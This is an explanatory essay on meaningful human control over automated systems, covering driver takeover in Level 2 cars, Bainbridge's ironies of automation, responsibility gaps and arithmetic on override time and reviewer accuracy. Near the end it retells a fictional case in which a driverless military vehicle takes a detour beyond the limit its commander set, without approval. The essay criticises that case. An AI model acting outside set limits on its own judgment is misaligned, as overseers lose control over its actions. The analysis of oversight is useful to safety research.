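# Can people meaningfully override automated systems they no longer control?

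## What it means to override an automated system

Overriding an automated system means stopping, reversing or replacing its actions or decisions. A pilot overrides an autopilot by disconnecting it and flying by hand, and a bank employee overrides a scoring program by approving a loan it turned down. Many automated cars, aircraft, weapons, decision tools and software agents have an operator, a person who supervises the system while it runs and may override it. Manufacturers and lawmakers commonly count the operator as a safeguard, and sometimes the operator is one. In other cases, the operator has an override control and a duty to use it, but no realistic chance of changing what happens.

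Suppose a car is steering, braking and accelerating by itself on a two-lane country road, and has pulled out to overtake at 50 km/h. Its sensors miss a motorcyclist, and it begins to steer across the motorcyclist's path. No chime sounds and no light comes on. An error like this, which the automation makes without warning the operator, is called a silent failure. The driver may turn the wheel or brake at any moment, but has only a few seconds to do so, and the car covers about fourteen metres each second. The example adapts a simulator experiment from *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), in which the automation was programmed to fail in this way. The 24 drivers in the experiment had a steering wheel but no pedals.

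Engineers class such a car as Level 2 on the scale set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). This industry standard runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, full driving automation. At Level 2, "partial driving automation", the system handles steering and speed together, while the driver watches the road at all times and deals with whatever the system gets wrong. *Levels of Automation*, a chart by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes the driver's part at this level as "You drive, you monitor." The system does the driving only from Level 3 upwards, and at Level 3 the driver must still take over on request. George and colleagues note that most driving automation on sale is Level 2.

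A level describes what the design expects of the driver, which may differ from what the driver does. Under the SAE International standard, a person who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control keeps the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". So we can tell from the label "Level 2" who ought to catch an error, but not whether anybody could. Many car buyers do not even know who ought to. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 92 per cent of European consumers believed that they could already buy a self-driving car, when no Level 3 car had reached the European market. The paper adds that newer Level 2 systems, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel, may be even harder to tell from Level 3.

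### Formal and effective control

The driver in the example has formal control, which means having the permission and the device needed to override. The steering wheel and brake work, and the driver is legally expected to use them. Effective control is more demanding, because it requires being able to notice a problem, understand it and change the outcome in time. The driver may be checking the mirror when the car begins to turn, or may see the turn but mistake it for the car moving back into its lane after overtaking. Even a driver who recognises the danger at once may be unable to respond in time because the motorcyclist is already too close.

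Writers on quite different systems set similar conditions for effective human intervention. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of large-scale risks from AI, people who are expected to intervene must know enough to see that something is wrong, have time to react and have a practical way to halt or limit the system. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues distinguish the authority to control a system from the ability to do so, which includes being able to perceive the state of the system and its surroundings. They conclude that people should be held responsible only for tasks they have authority to perform, and should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform. A Level 2 car that fails silently at close range violates the second requirement, because the driver has authority over a task that may be impossible for any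 driver.

Effective control depends on the error as well as the person. The same driver who cannot save the motorcyclist could easily correct a car drifting slowly towards the verge of an empty road. We should therefore ask which errors an operator could catch, rather than whether the operator is in control of the system overall.

Three other kinds of intervention are easy to confuse with an override. A veto comes before the system acts. If the car proposed each overtaking manoeuvre and waited for the driver to agree, refusing would carry little risk, because the car would stay in its lane. A shutdown ends the system's operation altogether, and it serves as an override only where stopping is safe. Switching off the automation in the middle of the swerve, and doing nothing else, would leave a car moving at 50 km/h with nobody steering it. Organisations can face the same difficulty. *How Could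 AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes one that has the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. A correction repairs the effects of an act once it is complete, which is possible when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment but not after a collision.

Correcting an automated system also takes more skill than stopping it. To stop it, a person only has to recognise an error, but to correct it, they have to be about as good at the task as the machine. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to sort the ways a person can take part in an automated decision, with a route planner as its example. In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the machine finish or halt it, as when the planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject. In an endpoint action, the machine does its work and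 then gives the person one real choice, such as which of several routes to take. In an involved interaction, the machine and the person pass the work back and forth, as when the planner consults the driver throughout. The scheme fits cars less well. It counts a self-driving test car as trivial monitoring because the driver could not alter how the software made its decisions. But the driver could still brake and steer, and being able to steer matters a good deal to the safety of others on the road, such as motorcyclists.

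### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe the operator's position by reference to a "loop". The word probably comes from control engineering, where a control loop is the cycle of sensing a change and responding to it. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, trace one of the earliest uses to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, which described situations in which a computer would direct the planes and leave the human controller "out of the loop". Finding that specialists disagreed about what the phrase meant, they proposed definitions for driving:

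- A driver is **in the loop** when physically controlling the vehicle and monitoring the driving situation.
- A driver is **on the loop** when the automation controls the vehicle and the driver monitors the situation, including what the automation is doing.
- A driver is **out of the loop** when not monitoring the situation, whoever or whatever is steering.

By these definitions, a daydreaming driver in an ordinary car is out of the loop. Monitoring requires the driver to understand how the situation is likely to develop, as well as watch the road. Merat and colleagues treat the three states as regions on a continuum. For instance, a driver who can feel the automation's corrections through the steering wheel stays partly in the loop.

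In writing about AI systems, "on the loop" and "out of the loop" usually describe how a system is set up rather than a person's state of mind. Chiodo and colleagues define a human on the loop as a supervisor who intervenes only when necessary, and a system with the human out of the loop as one that runs without direct human intervention. Problems arise when someone is on the loop in one sense but not the other. A Level 2 driver who is reading a text message, for example, is on the loop by design but isn't actually supervising the car. Even an attentive driver may have too little time to intervene.

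### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic explanation of why operators lose track of what an automated system is doing and struggle to take back control. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about chemical plants and flight decks, where a human operator was expected to take over in abnormal conditions. She argues that a designer who regards people as unreliable tries to eliminate the operator by automating whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection, with little thought given to supporting the person who must do them. In most such systems, the operator must still monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

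Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Experienced plant operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and swing around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may now control the process like an inexperienced operator. Operators also tend to be called on when something unusual is wrong with the process, so they need more skill than average after theirs has faded.

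Operators can also lose their knowledge of a process when they stop controlling it, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which a later generation would never acquire. Operators also need to know the current state of the process, which takes time to learn. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over in a hurry lacks this knowledge and must act on minimal information.

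The remaining task, monitoring, is harder than it sounds. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when it fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, if the computer is used because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, the person cannot check those decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task."

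She also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She advised that the system should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, she argued, the response must be automatic and reliable, and nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

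Bainbridge's point about skill loss probably applies less well to the overtaking car than her point about loss of awareness. Most people with a Level 2 car still do some of their driving by hand, and swerving away from an obstacle is the sort of well-practised response that she thought could buy time. The driver also has far less time to respond than operators in most of her plants. However, her paper is an argument based on other people's studies, and their results were mixed. In one study she cites, an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator, while manual control was better for a single simple task. As late as 2018, Merat and colleagues described the claim that automation compromises a driver's ability to intervene as common but "currently without concrete evidence". Bainbridge explains how automation could impair intervention, but experiments and accident records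 are needed to establish how large the effect is and in which settings it occurs.

### Oversight and control

Policies on automation often promise "human oversight" and "human control" as if they were the same. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that confusing them makes it hard to tell whether a safeguard works. They define control as acting at the operational level, before or during a system's operation, such as through a programmed limit or a person whose approval the system needs. Oversight happens at the level of management and governance, after the event, or both, and includes audits, accident reports and liability for harm. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight often finds them, repairs them or gives somebody a reason to avoid the next one. When oversight aims to prevent failures, it has to work through some form of control. For example,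 a monitor that flags an anomaly can only help prevent a failure if someone can act on the flag.

The boundary between oversight and control is hardest to draw in driving. Manheim and Homewood describe active oversight, in which a person monitors a system in real time and either triggers a control or fixes the failure. A driver exercises oversight by watching the road and control by turning the wheel. Active oversight can prevent harm only if the supervisor understands the system and can intervene in time. Some systems, such as fuel injection, act too fast for a person to supervise each action, and others are too opaque. Manheim and Homewood argue that when a language model changes the code of a complex program, tests can check the result, but watching the changes as they happen is not meaningful oversight, because even the program's developers often do not understand what a change will affect.

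Other writers, and many laws, use "human oversight" more broadly, to mean monitoring a system and intervening where needed to reduce harm. An organisation that uses this broad sense may set up monitoring and simply assume that someone can intervene. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that someone on board can take over in heavy rain. The same car with the same plan is no longer safe in heavy rain if its only passengers are children.

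### The control paradox

If the car hits the motorcyclist, the driver is an obvious person to blame, having had a working brake and a duty to watch the road. In the control paradox, an operator takes the blame for a system's behaviour, or for reacting badly to it, without having had effective control. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) notes that the law may hold a person fully responsible for a bad outcome that the person lacked sufficient control to prevent. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), organisations that have had an incident with an AI coding agent often hold a single engineer responsible, whether that engineer gave the approval, was watching the system or was on call at the time. Chiodo and colleagues warn of human "scapegoating", and borrow Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the operator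 who absorbs the blame.

The term "control paradox" has other meanings. Di Nucci (2020), in *The Control Paradox*, uses it for the way technologies meant to increase our control make us fear losing it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) uses it for technical controls that weaken control by making a system more complex.

Three questions remain for the driver in the overtaking car and for operators of other automated systems: whether an override can work with the time and information they have, who takes the blame when it fails, and what changes to machines, jobs or laws would help.

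## Philosophical accounts of when control is meaningful

Meaningful human control is broader than effective control because it applies to a machine together with the people who design, regulate and use it. The system must respond to human reasons, and it must be possible to fairly hold someone responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from arms control debates about autonomous weapons, and writers have since applied it to cars, surgical robots and hiring software. According to *Human-controllable AI*, it still has no universally accepted definition.

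Much later work builds on the account that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a human present is not enough for meaningful control. A person may be able to influence part of a process but not the part that matters morally, or may only press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Even someone who can change what the machine does may misjudge its capabilities. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that military operators are in a weak position partly because getting a full picture of the situation would take a long time, and armed forces use the system to save that time.

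### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of free will. In 1998, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are morally responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it, meaning that the process leading to the action responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man may know that he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but if his phobia stops him, he fails the first requirement because the process behind his inaction does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well but fails the second requirement, because the reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process through which people act, and turn these two requirements into conditions they call tracking and tracing.

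Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their test, which is what the system would do if things were different, on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A thermometer tracks temperature because the mercury would stand lower in a colder room. A good record does not establish tracking. In another of their examples, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

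The car that steers across the motorcyclist's path fails this test. Its designers and driver want it to avoid hitting people, and the law requires it to, yet it would have made the same turn on an empty road. The system includes its operator, so the car and driver together respond to the right reason if the driver would have seen the motorcyclist and braked in time, but not if the motorcyclist is too close for that.

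*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with classic control engineering, which concentrates on the causal link between a controller and a machine. Tracking concerns how well the machine's behaviour fits people's reasons and intentions. A driver can therefore hold a working steering wheel in a car that is not under meaningful human control, and a car with no steering wheel could in principle be under it.

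The reasons can be those of designers or legislators as well as the driver's. An automated car should stop at a stop sign even if its passenger would ignore it. The reasons also don't have to be good ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. In that case, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is to blame.

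Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that weighing reasons does not always identify one best action. A car that detects the motorcyclist late might brake hard and endanger whoever is behind, or swerve on to the verge and endanger its own passengers. If neither is better, designers cannot settle the choice by making the car respond to reasons. This is a real gap in the theory, but it does not justify what the car in the example did, because there is no reason to steer into a motorcyclist.

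Tracing requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person who designs, programs, deploys or operates it. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the time of a crash, but is responsible for it because they chose to drink before driving. If somebody secretly drugged the driver's tea, the crash traces back to that person instead.

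Tracing may fail in the case of the overtaking car because no one person understands both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. The driver may accept that supervising the car is their job but not know that its sensors can miss a motorcyclist. An engineer may know about the sensors but assume that drivers will catch the errors and answer for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same problem in the armed forces, where programmers know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, while commanders feel responsible but overestimate what it can do.

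The person responsible for an automated system must have suitable training, and the system must make it technically feasible for them to act, so declaring someone responsible is not enough. Kozlovski makes this point about the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Kozlovski adds that the theory deliberately leaves open how much the person must understand. It might be enough to know how the system usually behaves, or they might need expert knowledge of its inner workings. The difference matters a lot for silent failures, because knowing how a car usually behaves is little help in predicting the rare occasions when it does something else.

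### Four properties for designers

An engineer cannot build "responsiveness to moral reasons" directly. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore derived four more practical properties from tracking and tracing:

- The system has explicit limits on where and how it operates, which cover what it ought to do as well as what it can do.
- The people and the machine have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities.
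- People have the ability and authority they need to act on their responsibility.
- Every action of the machine has an explicit link to decisions by people who were aware of their moral responsibility when they made them.

The overtaking car could fail on all four. Its makers may have considered whether it could overtake on a two-lane road but not whether it should. The driver may believe the car has detected everything the driver has seen. The people on board may not have time to act. After a crash, investigators may find no record of who decided the sensors were good enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want links that work in both directions, so that people know what they are answerable for when they make a decision, and others can find that decision afterwards.

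The requirement for ability and authority rests on a rule that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from Flemisch and colleagues, who wrote about the balance between people and machines. The rule fits on one line:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People's responsibility should not exceed their ability. Ability here includes tools and time as well as skill, so a car that alerts even a skilled driver at the last second has reduced that driver's ability. Giving people the final say does not restore it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare a driver who has lost track of the traffic with a manager who has the final word on hiring but merely approves the software's recommendations. The manager could regain control by reading the applications, but the driver may have no way to regain it.

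The rule is more convincing as a limit on blame than as a guide to which controls a driver should have. Taken literally, it forbids giving the driver authority over a swerve that the driver can hardly ever correct, which would seem to mean removing the brake. But a brake that saves one motorcyclist in fifty is better than none, so it is sensible to keep the brake and stop treating it as proof that the driver could have prevented the crash. The rule also provides only a ranking, with no unit of measurement, so it cannot settle how much responsibility a driver with a small chance of success should bear.

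### What an operator needs

Tracking and tracing assess the whole system. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask a narrower question: when is a particular person effective at overseeing it? They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that the overseer needs four things:

- Causal power is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A disconnected stop button gives only a "pseudo-option".
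- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would help.
- Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it out, which requires attention as well as a clear head.
- Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role, above all the intention to reduce risk.

Different drivers of the overtaking car would lack different conditions.

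| What the driver does | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Sees the danger and brakes at once, but the motorcyclist is too close | Causal power |
| Sees the car turn, and thinks it is moving back into its lane | Epistemic access |
| Has dozed off after an hour in which nothing happened | Self-control |
| Sees the danger and has time to brake, but cannot be bothered | Fitting intentions |

Training might help the driver who misread the turn, but not one who had no manoeuvre left to make. Time pressure can remove more than one condition. Sterz and colleagues note that a few seconds' warning may be too short for someone to understand the problem, and that someone may be unable to press an override button that is available for only a split second. They still count it as a decision when an overseer hits the stop button by reflex as a factory robot is about to injure a worker.

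Intentions can also go wrong for less obvious reasons than laziness or malice. Someone who must file a report after every override may accept an output they believe is wrong because they doubt they could justify changing it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers cannot rule out bad intentions, but suggests that more motivating and satisfying work would make good intentions more likely.

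Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for reducing a risk if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Effective oversight is this responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, a driver who brakes at once but too late is not responsible for preventing the collision, and blaming them is a mistake. A driver who does not care enough to brake is ineffective but fully responsible. People in such roles seem to feel some of this difference. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash.

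The sleeping driver is harder to judge. They have no self-control while asleep and so no responsibility, but that seems too lenient if they set off exhausted. We can therefore apply the same conditions to the earlier decision to drive, as with the drunk driver. The driver may not be to blame for that decision either if they were well rested and watching a nearly faultless machine would put most people to sleep. Sterz and colleagues say that oversight is ineffective if it is so dull that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander.

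This account also treats effectiveness as a matter of degree, but leaves open how much is enough in a given setting. It therefore gives clear answers when a driver has no chance or an excellent one, but not when a driver has one chance in five.

### Responsibility gaps

*Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) attributes the idea of a responsibility gap to Andreas Matthias. He argued in 2004 that people may find it very difficult or impossible to predict and control machines that learn from their surroundings. Responsibility requires knowledge and control, so such a machine may cause harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

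In 2021 Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argued that learning is not the only cause of responsibility gaps, since opaque, complex or unpredictable systems can also create them. They divided the problem into four gaps, which Calvert and colleagues describe. A culpability gap exists when nobody can legitimately be blamed for a harm, which was Matthias's concern. A moral accountability gap exists when people become less able to understand their own behaviour and explain it to each other, as when a driver cannot say why their car swerved. A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation for a public agency's decision. An active responsibility gap exists when the people who design or use a system are not aware, capable or motivated enough to see their obligations.

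A remedy for one gap may leave the others open. For example, a data recorder might explain the swerve without identifying anyone to blame. The active responsibility gap matters most for preventing accidents because it exists, and can be closed, before any harm occurs.

Some apparent gaps in responsibility, and some unfair blame, arise because "responsible" has several meanings. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish four. A driver who switched on the automation is causally responsible for the crash, as one of its causes. The driver also has role responsibility, because the driver's job is to supervise the car, and the law may hold the driver liable. None of this establishes that the driver is morally responsible. Porter and colleagues add that a role must be practically achievable for the person who has it, and they give instantaneous takeover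 of an autonomous vehicle as an example of an unrealistic expectation. In the control paradox, people assign an unachievable role like this one and then treat failure in it as a moral fault.

Philosophers dispute whether true responsibility gaps exist. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a paper about military robots, denies that autonomous weapons create one. It argues that a series of human decisions always leads to the deployment of such a weapon, so there is always a chain of responsibility. But if the programmers did not feel answerable and the commanders did not understand the machine, none of the people in that chain meets the tracing condition. We may blame someone for not learning more, but whether they ought to have done so has to be established case by case.

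### Control at the moment or before it

Philosophical accounts differ on whether a person must be in control when a system acts or whether a good earlier decision is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe both positions in the debate on weapons. Peter Asaro and others hold that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. Roorda replies that commanders who follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, keep enough control without anyone taking part in the attack itself. Roorda argues that following the procedure ensures the weapon operates only where it does what the commanders intend, and that if they don't follow it, the blame for what happens can be traced to their decision to deploy the weapon.

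Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can be distant in time and space, but doubt that a procedure is enough to secure it. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular battlespace, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A general may be ordered to assess all this but be unable to do so.

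The same dispute arises over the driver's decision to switch on the automation. If the manufacturer clearly warned that the car may miss motorcyclists while overtaking, and the driver lets it overtake anyway, the case resembles that of the drunk driver. If the manufacturer hid the defect, the case is more like the drugged tea. Most real warnings probably fall in between, since they tell drivers that the system may fail at any time, but not when or how. A driver who accepts such a warning knowingly takes a risk. The driver may bear some responsibility for taking that risk, but taking it does not give the driver control over a particular swerve.

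Van den Hoven argues elsewhere that operators have a duty to check a system before relying on it. Pilots should find out whether an aircraft's automation will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency, or have someone else inspect it. A pilot who neglects this check and later cannot avoid a collision may be responsible because of the neglect. But pilots depend on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and the duty would be unfair if nobody could carry it out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have a matching duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. A private motorist can check far less than an airline can, so more of the duty should fall on the manufacturer.

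The best argument for control at the moment of action is that circumstances change. When a driver switches on an automated driving system, the motorcyclist it will later need to avoid may be nowhere in sight. If no human can respond to new facts in time, the machine has to. An earlier decision is therefore enough only if the machine will respond to the relevant reasons in the situations it is likely to encounter, and the person deciding has good grounds to think so. But a human decision made close to the event may give no meaningful control, as when an operator presses a button whenever a light comes on. Meaningful control depends on whether someone who understood the system could have changed the outcome, by a decision made either seconds or years beforehand.

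### Delegation and command

Giving up direct control can increase a person's control over what they care about. In *The Control Paradox*, a book about our fear of losing control to technology, Di Nucci distinguishes controlling something from having control over it, and delegating control from ceding or losing it, according to the book's table of contents and the publisher's description. Di Nucci also applies the paradox to politics, where voters delegate power to representatives so that experts can run the country, and may then feel powerless, which can feed populism.

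Anti-lock brakes are a simple example of successful delegation. When a driver brakes hard, the car releases and reapplies the brakes many times a second to stop the wheels from locking. The driver controls less of the braking but can still steer, and so has more control over where the car goes. *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, 2014) argues that a lack of direct and conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear machines. The difficulty is working out how much we can sustainably delegate.

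Di Nucci's argument is a good reply to the view that all automation reduces control, but it does not establish that any particular operator has kept control. Anti-lock brakes are an easy case for the argument, because they do one narrow thing that every driver wants. Automated overtaking is a harder case. It might bring a driver home safely more often, and so increase their control over the journey as a whole, while leaving them no control over one fatal swerve. The people who gain control may also not be the ones who take the blame. A haulage company that automates its lorries may gain control over delivery times, while the drivers on board become answerable for errors they cannot correct.

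Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". Their model is mission command, a military approach with roots in the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose of an operation, its limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues want robots to serve as these subordinates. They argue that constant supervision depends on a communications link that an enemy can disrupt, and that it slows down machines that armed forces use for their speed.

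A fictional story illustrates the proposal. A commander has to send a wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle, chooses one of three routes that it offers, and orders it to report any deviation that would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to message the commander but fails, then takes the detour because the mission's main purpose is to save the soldier. The commander learns of the detour when the vehicle is partway round, and approves.

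The detour turned out well, but the commander's approval did not control it, because it was already under way. Had there been an ambush on the new route, the commander would have had to answer for a choice that the vehicle made outside its limits. This arrangement is acceptable only if the vehicle can be trusted to balance the mission's purpose against its limits roughly as the commander would, which is the tracking condition again. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, and that verifying that a machine works under the same norms as a human subordinate remains an open challenge. They also worry that soldiers will misread machines. For example, a vehicle that follows the platoon sergeant around because of a quirk in its programming may look loyal, and soldiers may start to treat it like a dog.

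Human command also differs less from meaningful human control than it first appears. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight and intervention by a human operator, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never required that and explicitly allow for control at a distance. Human command is better understood as one way of trying to satisfy tracking and tracing when nobody can supervise the machine continuously.

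### Overriding what is beyond control

Whether people can meaningfully override a system they no longer control depends partly on what "no longer control" means. If it means only that they have delegated a task, they often can. A driver who lets the car steer but keeps watching the road has not lost control, because they can take the wheel if the car drifts towards the verge.

If "no longer control" means that people have no effective control over the decision in question, then by definition they cannot meaningfully override the system. Effective control includes being able to change the outcome in time, so a person without it has no override that anyone can rely on. They can still press the brake or wrench the wheel, and may be lucky, but a safety plan cannot depend on luck, and it would be unfair to blame someone for being unlucky.

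People can still exercise control earlier or from another position. The driver can decide not to use the system on country roads, and the manufacturer can stop the car from overtaking there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that road authorities could give automated vehicles separate lanes, so that cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians never meet them. Sterz and colleagues' conditions apply to these people too. A manufacturer that had no way of knowing about a defect did not have effective control over it either, although it may have had the power to test the car more thoroughly.

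We can't work out from a definition how many real errors are beyond an operator's control, because that depends on speeds, distances and how quickly people react. The same swerve may be easy to correct from a hundred metres away but impossible from ten.

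## Calculating whether an intervention can change the outcome

At 50 km/h, a car reaches a stationary object 100 metres ahead in 7.2 seconds and one 10 metres ahead in 0.7 seconds. Arithmetic like this can rule out some overrides without an experiment. We can calculate whether an operator has enough time, whether their corrections do more good than harm, whether there are enough operators, and how much they contribute to the outcome. An operator who passes one of these tests may still fail another.

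### Time

An override can prevent harm only if the operator and the machine finish responding before the harm occurs:

time to notice + time to understand + time to choose + time to act + machine's response time < time before harm

Suppose, for illustration, that the driver of the overtaking car needs 1.5 seconds to notice that the car is turning, 1.5 to understand that it is heading for the motorcyclist, 0.5 to choose what to do and 1.0 to do it, and that the car needs another 0.5 to respond. The total is 5 seconds. If the car will hit the motorcyclist in 4 seconds, the driver is a second too late despite making no mistake. A warning that cut the noticing time to 0.5 seconds would reduce the total to 4 seconds, which is still too late to prevent the collision.

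The US nuclear regulator's guidance on what plant staff must do by hand during a fire, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NRC, 2007), measures the available time from the cue for action to the harm. In a silent failure, the only cue is the error itself, so this period starts late. The guidance also counts the time it takes to fetch equipment, walk to the right place and check that the action worked.

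The same guidance separates feasible actions from reliable ones. If a crew succeeds in one attempt out of three, the action is feasible but may not be reliable. A reliable action needs spare time in case the crew meets a locked door, a stiff handwheel or smoke, or is slower than the crew in the demonstration. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) cites a rule of thumb that a safety function in a process plant should respond in less than half the time the process takes to become dangerous. By that standard, the driver's 5-second response would be adequate only if the collision were more than 10 seconds away.

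The inequality can underestimate the chance that an intervention will help. It adds the stages together, but a driver may brake by reflex before understanding what is wrong. It also treats harm as all or nothing, but braking too late to avoid a collision may still make it less severe. In other cases the inequality overestimates the chance, because the right action may have changed by the time it takes effect. *LAVQA* (2025), a paper on remote driving, therefore judges a remote operator's command by the probability of avoiding a collision when the car carries it out, rather than when the operator sees the scene. At 50 km/h, the car moves seven metres during a half-second delay. Simulator experiments can replace the invented times in the example with measured ones.

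Engineers apply the same reasoning to systems with no human in the chain. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) adds up the times for detection, logic, communication, actuation and physical response at the Large Hadron Collider, and notes that some failures happen too fast for any such chain to stop them. For software, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) divides the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to review it. If the result is below one, nobody can approve each action in time, so an organisation must either let the software act without approval or not automate the task. The paper gives even more weight to whether an action can be undone, because undoing an error limits its harm.

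### Accuracy

A reviewer with plenty of time can still make the results worse. In another illustrative example, a bank's software clears 1,000 payments, 20 of them fraudulent. A reviewer checks them all, catches 60 per cent of the fraudulent payments (12) and wrongly blocks 3 per cent of the 980 genuine ones (about 29), so the number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to about 37.

| | Without review | With review |
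|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments cleared | 20 | 8 |
| Genuine payments blocked | 0 | 29.4 |
| Total errors | 20 | 37.4 |

The reviewer is much better at catching fraud than these totals suggest, but there are 49 genuine payments for every fraudulent one, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many errors. Review may still be worthwhile if clearing a fraudulent payment is much worse than blocking a genuine one. It prevents 12 errors of the first kind and creates 29.4 of the second, so it pays only if a missed error is more than 29.4 ÷ 12 = 2.45 times as bad as a wrong override. In general, review pays if

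M ÷ W > f(1 − e) ÷ (d × e)

where M is the cost of a missed error, W the cost of a wrong override, e the machine's error rate, d the share of errors the reviewer catches, and f the share of right decisions the reviewer overturns.

The threshold rises as the software improves. If the software made only 2 errors in 1,000 and the reviewer's rates stayed the same, a missed error would have to be about 25 times as bad as a wrong override for review to do more good than harm. In the original example, review would reduce the total number of errors if the reviewer blocked fewer than about 1.2 per cent of genuine payments and still caught 60 per cent of the fraud.

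The calculation leaves out the reviewer's wages and any delay. It assumes that every caught error is put right and that the reviewer is equally likely to catch an error whatever its cost. Someone who catches only 30 per cent of frauds, but nearly all the large ones, could be worth more than the formula gives. Experiments on overruling automated recommendations have measured detection rates. As a rough industry benchmark, HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives a typical assumption that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action on one demand in ten. This is consistent with HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, which allows for a risk reduction of up to a factor of ten from the more basic class of safety alarms that rely on an operator. Both figures are for operators responding to an alarm, which a reviewer looking for silent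 errors doesn't have.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) bases a calculation on real costs from a cheese factory in Israel, where a sensor signals to the control room that a milk tank is empty and needs washing. If the sensor is wrong and the operator starts the wash, detergent ruins the remaining milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Looking inside the tank first delays production by 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels.

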